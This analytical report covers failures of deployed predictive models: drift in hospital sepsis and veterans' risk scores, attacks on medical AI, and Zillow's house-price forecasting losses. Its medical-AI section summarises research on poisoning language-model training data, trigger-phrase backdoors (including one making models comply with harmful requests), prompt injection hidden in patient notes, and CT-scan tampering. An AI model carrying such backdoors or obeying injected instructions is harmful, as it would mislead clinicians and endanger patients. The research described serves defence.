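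Wong, Cao and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct, so these figures do not show that the model had become less accurate. In the first wave, more than a quarter of hospitalized Covid-19 patients died or moved to intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have identified patients in danger. The alerts could still have been a nuisance, because hospitals had planned to respond to them as signs of a bacterial infection, which antibiotics can treat.

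The shutdown at Michigan was temporary. Michigan was using alerts from the first version of the model again when it introduced the second version in November 2024, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Other sepsis models did not produce a surge in alerts during the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. The AUC did not change significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change how useful the models would have been for decisions. The researchers had also removed inputs that gave away the diagnosis, such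 as those that typically appear only once a doctor suspects the condition. However, they tested the models on past records, and several of them work for Dedalus, the company that developed the models.

### Poor fit and drift

The 2021 Michigan study, often cited as an example of drift, covered a single period of less than a year, before the pandemic, so it could not show a decline in accuracy. The model found 33 per cent of sepsis cases. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, misread this evidence when they write that the model's accuracy declined substantially as medical practice and patients changed, and that it identified only 7 per cent of sepsis cases. The 7 per cent (183 patients) were the cases that the model flagged and in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time.

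To establish drift, researchers need to measure accuracy at the same hospital at two times, using the same definition of sepsis. The closest comparison for Michigan is between the AUC of 0.63 up to October 2019 and the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found for a period that ran to the end of 2020. This evidence is weak because the periods overlap and the definitions differ slightly, but it gives no sign of a collapse in accuracy during the pandemic, even though the number of alerts jumped.

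The low AUC at Michigan looks more like a poor fit from the start. Epic had trained the model on data from three other organisations, and its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis found an average AUC of 0.65 across more than 900,000 patients, and attributed 99.7 per cent of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

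A hospital can detect a poor fit before it turns on the alerts by testing the model on its own recent patients. Drift can only appear later, so a good initial result does not rule it out. An editorial published with the 2021 study, which Fierce Healthcare summarised, said that a model that works in one place or period may not work in another.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different method, combining many small decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own data. The table shows the results at the threshold where the model found 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

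| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7 to 14 per cent. The new version did better at every site. It was still fairly accurate, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This time the independent results roughly matched Epic's own AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

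The last column of the table overstates how well the model would work for a doctor in an emergency department. The new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, and the model could not have given a usable warning for any of them.

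The threshold scores also vary widely between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60 per cent of cases, so it would find fewer if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Its staff might not notice, because they would mainly see a welcome drop in alerts.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts between March and August 2024, without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters for the definition of sepsis on which they had trained it. But two-thirds of these encounters were emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Very few of them had sepsis, and a model can get a high AUC by giving such patients low scores. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, where doctors find the decision harder, the AUC was 0.75.

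At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21 per cent of encounters and found 82 per cent of sepsis cases, but only 11 per cent of its alerts were correct. Accuracy did not drift over the study's five and a half months, but that is too short a period to show whether it would hold in later years. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version for live predictions, and more than 100 organisations still using the first.

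### What drift does to 100 patients

Drift is easier to see when everything else is held fixed. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on records of intensive care patients from 2008–2010 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The network predicted, four hours after admission to intensive care, whether a patient would develop sepsis within a week. Its AUC was 0.09 lower on patients from 2017–2019 than on other patients from 2008–2010.

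In a hypothetical example, 11 of 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis, and staff act whenever the model puts a patient's risk above 10 per cent.

| | Model used in 2008–2010 | Same model used in 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases found | 7 | 6 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 4 | 5 |
| False alarms | 25 | 32 |
| Patients flagged | 32 | 38 |
| Sensitivity | 7/11 = 64% | 6/11 = 55% |
| Positive predictive value | 7/32 = 22% | 6/38 = 16% |

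The percentages are calculated from patient counts rounded to whole numbers. Before this rounding, Guo and colleagues report that sensitivity fell from 65 to 57 per cent, and their positive predictive values are the same as those in the table.

Using a model almost a decade old led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms. In a unit with 1,000 patients a year and the same rate of sepsis, that would mean about nine more missed cases and 71 more false alarms a year. Staff would have to check more patients and would find fewer who are ill. Raising or lowering the threshold would not help much, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

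Newer training data helped. A model trained on records from 2008 to 2016 missed three of 11 cases in 2017–2019 and raised 29 false alarms. More elaborate methods, designed to find patterns that stay the same over time, did no better than this ordinary retraining.

Guo and colleagues chose sepsis for the example because predictions of sepsis lost more accuracy than predictions of the other three outcomes they studied, which included death and the need for a ventilator. The model was a research model that no hospital used on patients, and a hospital might have replaced it sooner. The example shows how a given loss of accuracy translates into errors, but it provides little evidence of how common such losses are.

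### The Veterans' risk score

The largest study of drift in a working medical model is *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). It examines the Care Assessment Needs score used by the US Veterans Health Administration, the country's largest health system. The score ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of dying or going into hospital in the next 90 days. Staff use it to decide who needs more help with their care, and administrators use it to measure the quality of services. The researchers studied scores from each December from 2016 to 2020, for about 7.2 million veterans in all, and outcomes up to the following March. The version they studied was trained on 2016 data and went into use in January 2019, so they calculated the scores for 2016 to 2018 afterwards.

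Kolla and colleagues counted veterans in the top tenth of scores as high-risk. Between the first and last years, the positive predictive value of this label fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, and the number of veterans wrongly labelled high-risk rose by an estimated 18,288. The AUC stayed stable. Some of the yearly figures below are calculated from the shares of correct and incorrect labels they report.

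| Date of score | Veterans who died or went into hospital within 90 days | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.76% | 48% | 18.3% |
| December 2017 | 3.88% | 48% | 18.7% |
| December 2018 | 3.89% | 47% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.13% | 50% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 2.97% | 48% | 14.3% |

Almost all of the fall came from the outcome becoming rarer. Because the label always goes to a tenth of veterans, its positive predictive value is roughly

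positive predictive value = sensitivity × rate of outcome / 0.10

With the 2016 sensitivity and the 2020 outcome rate, this calculation gives 14.4 per cent, close to the actual 14.3. The score identified veterans who would die or go into hospital about as well as it had four years earlier, but fewer veterans had those outcomes. This is a change in P(Y), the outcome rate, whereas in the Boston example the rate of sepsis stayed fixed and the model itself did worse.

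Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in 19 of the model's inputs, many of them connected with the pandemic. Veterans had fewer in-person visits, more telephone and video visits, and fewer blood tests. But when they retrained the model without these inputs, the drift was as large as before. That makes sense if the main cause was the lower rate of the outcome, which removing inputs cannot change.

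Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, but the yearly figures only partly fit this explanation. The largest drop in the outcome rate, from 3.89 to 3.13 per cent, came in the 90 days after December 2019, most of which passed before Covid-19 disrupted American hospitals. The study looked for gradual drift between 2016 and 2018 and for sudden drift between 2019 and 2020, so the biggest change fell between the two comparisons. Something other than the pandemic probably lowered the rate that winter, perhaps a change in care or in how hospitals recorded it.

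The model was most poorly calibrated for the veterans with the highest predicted risks, the group most likely to receive extra services. Kolla and colleagues do not break the drift down by race or sex, so they could have missed a larger loss of accuracy for Black veterans or for women, who made up less than a tenth of the patients.

The score also affects a measure of how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. This share was 2.9 per cent with the 2018 scores and 2.8 per cent with the 2020 scores. But the proportion of these patients who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61 to 69 per cent. An administrator looking only at the share receiving care would not have seen that the group had become somewhat healthier. The additional patients who avoided death and hospital may still have needed the care, since someone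 can be seriously ill for much longer than 90 days.

### From errors to patients

Researchers have measured these models' errors much better than the harm the models do. None of the studies of the Epic model or the Veterans' score shows how many patients died or became sicker because a prediction was less accurate than expected. The explanations of how the errors could harm patients are plausible, but each includes a step that researchers have inferred.

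The most serious harm occurs when the model misses a case and the patient goes untreated. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. But doctors and nurses can still treat patients the model misses, and at Michigan 60 per cent of the 1,709 sepsis cases without an alert received timely antibiotics. Treatment was late or absent in the other 680 or so, but it might have been just as late without the model. The model would have made things worse only if staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was safe, and the Michigan study did not test this.

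False alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, fluids and blood tests. Antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, and too much fluid can harm patients with weak hearts. Dutta and colleagues warn that alerts set to catch most sepsis cases could lead doctors to overtreat the majority who do not have sepsis. Their concern is reasonable, but their model ran silently, so it did not lead to any treatment.

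Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to pay less attention to alerts after too many false ones. At Michigan, clinicians would have had to examine 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved a sepsis patient who had not received antibiotics in time. A nurse who learned that the alerts were rarely useful would usually be right, but might then ignore an alert for a patient who needed treatment.

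The evidence for alert fatigue is these ratios and the nurses' complaints in 2020. That staff overlooked real cases because of the alerts is an inference from their measured number. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated that silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts from the second version, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

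An alert may also call out a rapid-response team, specialists who treat patients whose condition is suddenly getting worse. While the team responds to a false alarm, it cannot attend to anyone else. Kolla and colleagues write that the extra sepsis alerts early in the pandemic were "likely" responsible for disrupted care or inefficient use of these teams. Their source counted alerts at 24 hospitals but did not track the teams' work. The claim may be true, but it relies on an assumption about how staff responded to the alerts.

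The existing outcome studies test whether sepsis alerts help patients, not whether patients are harmed when the alerts lose accuracy. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of various kinds of alerts and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced them. For Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues found only one study that showed a possible benefit, in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44 per cent lower after the alerts began. They give good reasons to doubt that figure. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives.

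If accurate alerts save lives, less accurate ones presumably save fewer. This is the best argument that the loss of accuracy harmed patients, but the size of any harm is unknown because nobody has compared death rates under more and less accurate versions of the same model.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A model can appear to lose accuracy when its alerts lead to successful treatment. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of these cases, only 20 patients develop sepsis, and the model's measured positive predictive value is 20 per cent instead of 40.

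The hospital could then harm patients by trying to repair the model. If it retrained the model on these patients' records, the new version would estimate a 20 per cent risk for similar patients. With an alert threshold of 30 per cent, it would no longer flag them, doctors would no longer treat them early, and 40 in every 100 would again develop sepsis. Fosset and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which the model learns to associate dangerous symptoms with good outcomes. The records would be accurate and free of tampering, but they would no longer show what happens to patients without treatment.

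Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as a case only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a doctor orders both because of an alert, a doubtful patient can become a recorded case, and the prediction appears correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated does not count as a missed case. The researchers found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the health systems began using the second version, which suggests that the new alerts had not added many such doubtful cases. But all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version, so the earlier rate may have included some.

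The same uncertainty affects the Veterans' score. If extra care had kept some high-risk veterans out of hospital, the study would have counted them as false positives. Kolla and colleagues had no comparable group of veterans without the score, so they could not separate successful care from other reasons for the lower hospitalisation rate.

A silent test like the one in Massachusetts avoids the problem because nobody sees the scores, so they can't affect care. It works best before a hospital starts using the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital can also show the alerts for a random half of patients and compare the two groups' outcomes. Fosset and colleagues support trials for measuring the effect on patients, but point out that a conventional trial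 can take years, and the hospital may be using a different model by then.

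## Corrupted training data and altered scans in medical AI

Hospital risk scores can lose accuracy without an attacker. Researchers have also deliberately caused errors in medical AI by corrupting the text that language models learn from and by altering the CT scans that doctors and software read. None of these experiments affected a real patient's care, but some were much closer to the conditions of a working hospital than others.

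### False medical text in training data

A large language model learns to generate text by training on a huge collection of writing, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so an attacker may be able to poison the training data without breaking into the developer's computers.

Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which they generated for $5, and increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent, they wrote in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.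 At this level of poisoning, more than 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information, TechSpot reported.

The 4.8 per cent increase could be relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 7 per cent of the time, a relative increase of 4.8 per cent would add about three harmful answers per 1,000, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would add 48. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, so ordinary questions from patients might produce fewer errors.

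Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, but they did not carry out the attack. For the estimate, they kept the share of false text at 0.001 per cent and counted only the cost of writing it.

The simulated attacker edits the dataset directly, whereas a real one would have to publish the articles and hope that the developer's software collected them and did not filter them out. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies this step. It develops a way to estimate how much of the text that outsiders post on other people's websites, through public discussion features, would survive collection and filtering. It concludes that this is a possible route for an attack, which makes the simulation more realistic. But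 an attacker who got false text through the filters would still need a hospital to use the resulting model.

### Why standard tests missed the damage

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, calls this result unexpected.

This is partly because a few planted errors barely change an average, as with the bank's loan model described earlier. If five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were about vaccines, a model that started getting all five wrong would score only half a percentage point lower.

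This does not explain everything, because TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. The test format may also matter, since many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option may still make a false claim when it writes a paragraph of advice.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in October 2025, describes an attack on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The poisoned models gave different advice about drug combinations, vaccines and scans, but their scores on medical benchmarks again stayed level despite the planted errors. The attacker needs control of the fine-tuning data, which a supplier might have but a member of the public normally would not.

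*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) reports an experiment in which general language models were trained further on plausible false claims. At poisoning ratios of 50 to 100 per cent, more than 55 per cent of responses switched from the correct fact to the false one, without a drop in overall performance. These ratios are far higher than an outsider could achieve across a whole training dataset, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can lose particular facts while keeping its general ability than that the attack is easy.

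A hospital could look for planted errors by asking a model many questions on the subjects where a mistake would be most dangerous. This would catch false claims about common vaccines more reliably than a general exam would. But it would work only if the hospital thought to test the subject the attacker chose.

### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues propose a defence that checks each answer instead of the model. A program compares the medical claims in an answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program flags answers that do not match the graph. It needs no information about whether the model was poisoned or who did it.

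In tests, the screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers and missed about one in 12. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a positive predictive value of 81.3 per cent, but the combined score in the same article (an F1 of 85.7 per cent) implies a value nearer 80. Either way, about one flagged answer in five was a false alarm.

False alarms would probably be more common in real use, where harmful answers are likely to be rarer. If half of the answers in the test were harmful, the screen would have wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of the good ones. If only 70 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the same screen would catch 64 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so about a quarter of the flagged answers would be harmful. A developer could still use the screen to send doubtful answers to a second check, but doctors who saw every flag might start to ignore them.

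The screen's accuracy also depends on what the graph contains. A correct statement about a new treatment may have no matching link yet, and a wrong dose could pass if the graph records only that the drug treats the disease.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

The estimate of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, so larger datasets require more false text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document linked a trigger phrase to random nonsense, so a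 model with a working backdoor would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work at any size with 100. In the largest model's training data, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

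This result may not apply to false medical claims. If it did, an attacker would need far fewer than the 40,000 articles. Almost nothing in the clean text mentions a backdoor's trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts the poisoned documents. The clean text does include true claims about vaccines that contradict false ones, and a larger dataset contains more of them. The amount of clean text may therefore matter much more for planting a false medical belief than for planting a backdoor.

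The main experiment also doesn't show that anyone can alter a diagnosis. It made models produce gibberish, which would put a tool out of action for a while, but no doctor would mistake it for medical advice. An attacker who wanted a wrong diagnosis would have to teach the model a plausible falsehood and then get the trigger into the right patient's record. Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes" and notes that earlier researchers found more complex ones harder to plant. It adds that getting documents into the training data was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough of them.

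Souly and colleagues planted other behaviours in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean portion grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. These results make a medical backdoor more plausible, though none of the experiments involved medicine.

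They also left open whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, reports planted behaviour that survived the later stages. After the first stage, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of clean models' scores. However, the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

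### False information in prompts and patient notes

An attacker can manipulate a medical language model without poisoning its training data, by hiding instructions in the web pages or patient records that many tools read before they answer. This is called prompt injection. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a hidden instruction in a patient's notes that makes the model's summary include a condition the patient may not have.

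Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested prompt injection attacks on commercial models in 216 conversations with simulated patients. The attacks succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials. In some trials, the models recommended drugs that can seriously harm a fetus, such as thalidomide. The tests assumed that the attacker could already insert text into the conversation.

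False information can mislead a medical AI model without any hidden instruction. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that nine leading models, tested with more than a million prompts, could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. An accidental error in a note could therefore have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, manipulated input is often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents. This seems right when an attacker is targeting one patient, since changing a note is far easier than influencing a model's training. Poisoned training data could do more total damage, because every hospital using the model would get the same errors.

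### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, the best-known experiment on altered scans, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built one program that adds lung tumours to CT scans and another that removes them. Each program redraws a small block of the three-dimensional image to fit the surrounding tissue. This is input manipulation, as in the attacks on weather data.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Lung cancer screening software that had won a competition in 2017 analyzed the same scans. The table shows how many patients each radiologist and the software misdiagnosed.

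| Type of scan | Radiologist, 2 years | Radiologist, 5 years | Radiologist, 7 years | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tumours removed | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered, with cancer | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unaltered, without cancer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans and 170 in 180 readings of altered ones. For removed tumours, Mirsky and colleagues' summary gives somewhat higher error rates than these counts, at 94 per cent for the radiologists and 100 per cent for the software. On either set of figures, using the software as a second opinion would have given a hospital almost no protection, because the software made the same mistakes as the radiologists.

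Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each type. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the patients with added tumours and 87 per cent of those with removed ones. These rates are rough, since each comes from only 15 readings. The warning helped more with added tumours, partly because one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. It also made the radiologists suspect genuine scans.

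A cruder attack, in which the researchers pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, was much less effective. The radiologist with five years' experience recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

The radiologists thought about a third of the tumours added to the scans called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and all of them required some follow-up. A biopsy would probably find no cancer, but the patient would still have gone through an invasive procedure and a frightening wait. Removing a tumour from a scan may be more dangerous, because a patient whose scan looks healthy has less reason to return for another test.

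The researchers also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small device on its radiology department's network and intercepted scans of a medical dummy. The hospital did not encrypt this traffic effectively, and the supplier of its image storage system said encrypting it was not common practice. This is the only experiment described here that tested part of an attack inside a working hospital. But the radiologists had read altered scans from a public research collection, so nobody followed a false image from the scanner to a treatment decision.

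### Poisoned imaging models and other hospital systems

Later research has also examined attacks on the software that reads the scans. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025. They report that, in the type of neural network most common in radiology, 100 to 500 poisoned images can plant a backdoor that works on 70 to 95 per cent of images containing its trigger. Most of these tests used general image collections, and only some used medical images.

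They used this evidence to construct eight hypothetical attacks on hospital AI. In one, an employee with ordinary access to a hospital's image archive adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The retrained model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. The hospital might not suspect an attack, because the errors would resemble known inequalities in medical care. The other scenarios include a corrupted scheduling program for operating rooms, biased rankings of patients for organ transplants, and a poisoned model that a supplier distributes to as many as 200 institutions.

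Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of their scenarios and low for the other three. They reserve a high rating for attacks that relevant healthcare experiments directly support, and no scenario gets one. Their estimate that a hospital might take 6 to 12 months or longer to detect an attack is also expert judgement, not a measurement.

The most elaborate scenario requires no access to a computer system. An organiser pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, which AI note-taking software enters into their medical records. The hospital later trains its models on those records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at no more than $200,000 and rate their confidence as low. The plan would require hundreds of people to keep it secret for at least a year.

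Federated learning poses a more realistic danger. It protects privacy by letting several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. But one compromised hospital can send corrupted updates to the model, and the source of an error is harder to find because the other hospitals cannot inspect the records behind those updates. Abtahi and colleagues say that privacy laws also make it harder to search for suspicious patterns across patients, though they concede that the laws do not forbid such searches for security purposes.

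Methods for detecting poisoned imaging models are still at an early stage. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) warns that hospitals have adopted imaging AI faster than tools for checking its security have developed. It combines two existing detection methods and sets out a comparison of the combination with each method alone, at three poisoning rates.

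### Motives and known incidents

Money is the simplest motive. Mirsky and colleagues describe a person who takes out disability insurance, stages an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to their own scan. A company that earned money from each scan could gain from a model that recommended more of them, and in the fine-tuning experiment, poisoned data changed a model's advice about scans. But someone can already defraud an insurer by submitting false bills, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, so altering a scan makes more sense when the insurer demands medical evidence.

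Extortion could work even if the attacker changed very little. In another of Mirsky and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. If a hospital had 10,000 recent scans and knew that five were altered, it could not fully trust any of them. It could find the altered ones by comparing the scans with untouched copies or by checking digital signatures added by the scanner. If it had neither, it might have to scan many patients again.

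Other attackers might want to cause harm. Mirsky and colleagues list possible aims including sabotaging research, forcing a politician out of office with a false cancer diagnosis, and murder. Abtahi and colleagues add sabotage of a rival health system and attacks on a particular group of patients, and suggest that a drug company might try to influence prescriptions. These are guesses about motives, and none of the researchers estimates how likely any of them is.

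None of these studies documents a real attack that corrupted a medical model's training data or altered a patient's scan to change a diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are "not documented incidents". *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* says that, as of late 2025, no publicly documented large-scale breach of healthcare data had been traced directly to a weakness specific to generative AI. An attack that caused a false diagnosis would be harder to recognise than a data breach. A hospital usually notices when criminals lock its computers, because they ask for money. A missed tumour looks like a radiologist's mistake, so the hospital would have little reason to check whether someone had altered the scan.

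## House-price forecasts at Zillow Offers

Between 2018 and 2021 Zillow, an American property website, bought houses at prices based on a forecast of what each would sell for a few months later. It closed Zillow Offers after finding that it had paid too much for thousands of houses. Although nobody had attacked the forecasting model, the case shows how people can exploit a model's errors just by choosing which offers to accept. The cost of the errors is also recorded in audited accounts, whereas the harm from inaccurate hospital scores is largely unknown.

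### Growth and closure

Zillow Offers began in April 2018. An owner who wanted a quick sale could ask for a cash offer, and Zillow would buy the house, renovate it and resell it. Companies that do this are called iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, Zillow's chief executive, Richard Barton, wanted to trade 5,000 houses a month and reach $20 billion in revenue within five years.

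An algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set the offers. Zillow already published the Zestimate, an estimate of the value of most American homes, and in 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its opening offer for some houses. But for Zillow Offers, it also had to predict what a house would sell for after renovation. On a November earnings call, Zillow (2021) said this required forecasting prices three to six months ahead.

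Figures from Zillow's 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, show that the business grew quickly. The last row covers the company's Homes segment, which was almost entirely Zillow Offers.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses sold | 5,337 | 15,436 |
| Average selling price | $320,500 | $387,600 |
| Revenue from Zillow Offers | $1.7 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Loss before tax, Homes segment | $320 million | $881 million |

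In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. On 18 October Zillow said that it would sign no more contracts that year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, reports emerged that it was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce, which The Real Deal (2022) put at about 2,000 jobs.

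Barton's explanation in the closure announcement from Zillow (2021) was that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

### How much of the loss came from overpaying

In 2021, Zillow had to write down $407.9 million on houses that were worth less than they had cost. It attributed this to "unintentionally purchasing homes" at prices above its current estimates of what they would sell for. The write-down covers part of the cost of overpaying and is a little under half of the Homes segment's loss. The rest of the loss includes staff, technology, interest, selling costs and $71 million for winding down the business. The segment had also lost money in 2020, so accurate forecasts might not have made it profitable.

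The write-down is an imperfect measure of forecast error because accountants subtract selling costs from a house's expected selling price before comparing it with what the house has cost. If Zillow had spent $400,000 on a house and expected to sell it for $410,000, with selling costs of $20,000, it would have written off $10,000 even though the house would sell for more than it had cost.

A write-down also depends on a new forecast, which can be wrong too. By November 2021 Zillow had written down $304 million and expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The year's write-downs were much less than the sum of these two figures, though Zillow may have recorded some of the expected losses as losses on sales. According to RISMedia (2022), Barton told investors in February 2022 that houses were selling faster and at better prices than Zillow had projected. By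 then Zillow had sold, or agreed to sell, more than 85 per cent of the houses it expected to resell during the closure, so the loss depended mostly on actual sale prices.

The Real Deal put the average loss at about $25,000 per house sold, before interest. That is 6.4 per cent of the year's average selling price.

### Why a forecast that is right on average can lose money

A company that is equally likely to value a house too high or too low will still buy mostly houses that it has overvalued, because owners who receive an offer below what their house is worth can sell to someone else. Economists call this adverse selection, and it prevents the company's errors from cancelling out.

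Suppose that every house is worth $400,000 and that the company offers exactly what its model predicts. The errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 5 per cent, or $20,000. Each owner knows the true value and sells only if the offer is higher. The company then buys half of the houses, all of them at too high a price. Its average overpayment is the average size of the positive errors:

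average overpayment = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × σ

The average overpayment is about $16,000 if the standard deviation is $20,000, and about $32,000 if it is 10 per cent. In both cases the company loses money on every purchase, even though the model's forecasts are right on average.

The MAPE would not reveal the problem, because it ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the MAPE is about 4 per cent for the houses the company buys, for those it fails to buy and for all the houses together. But the forecasts are on average 4 per cent too high for the houses it buys and 4 per cent too low for the others.

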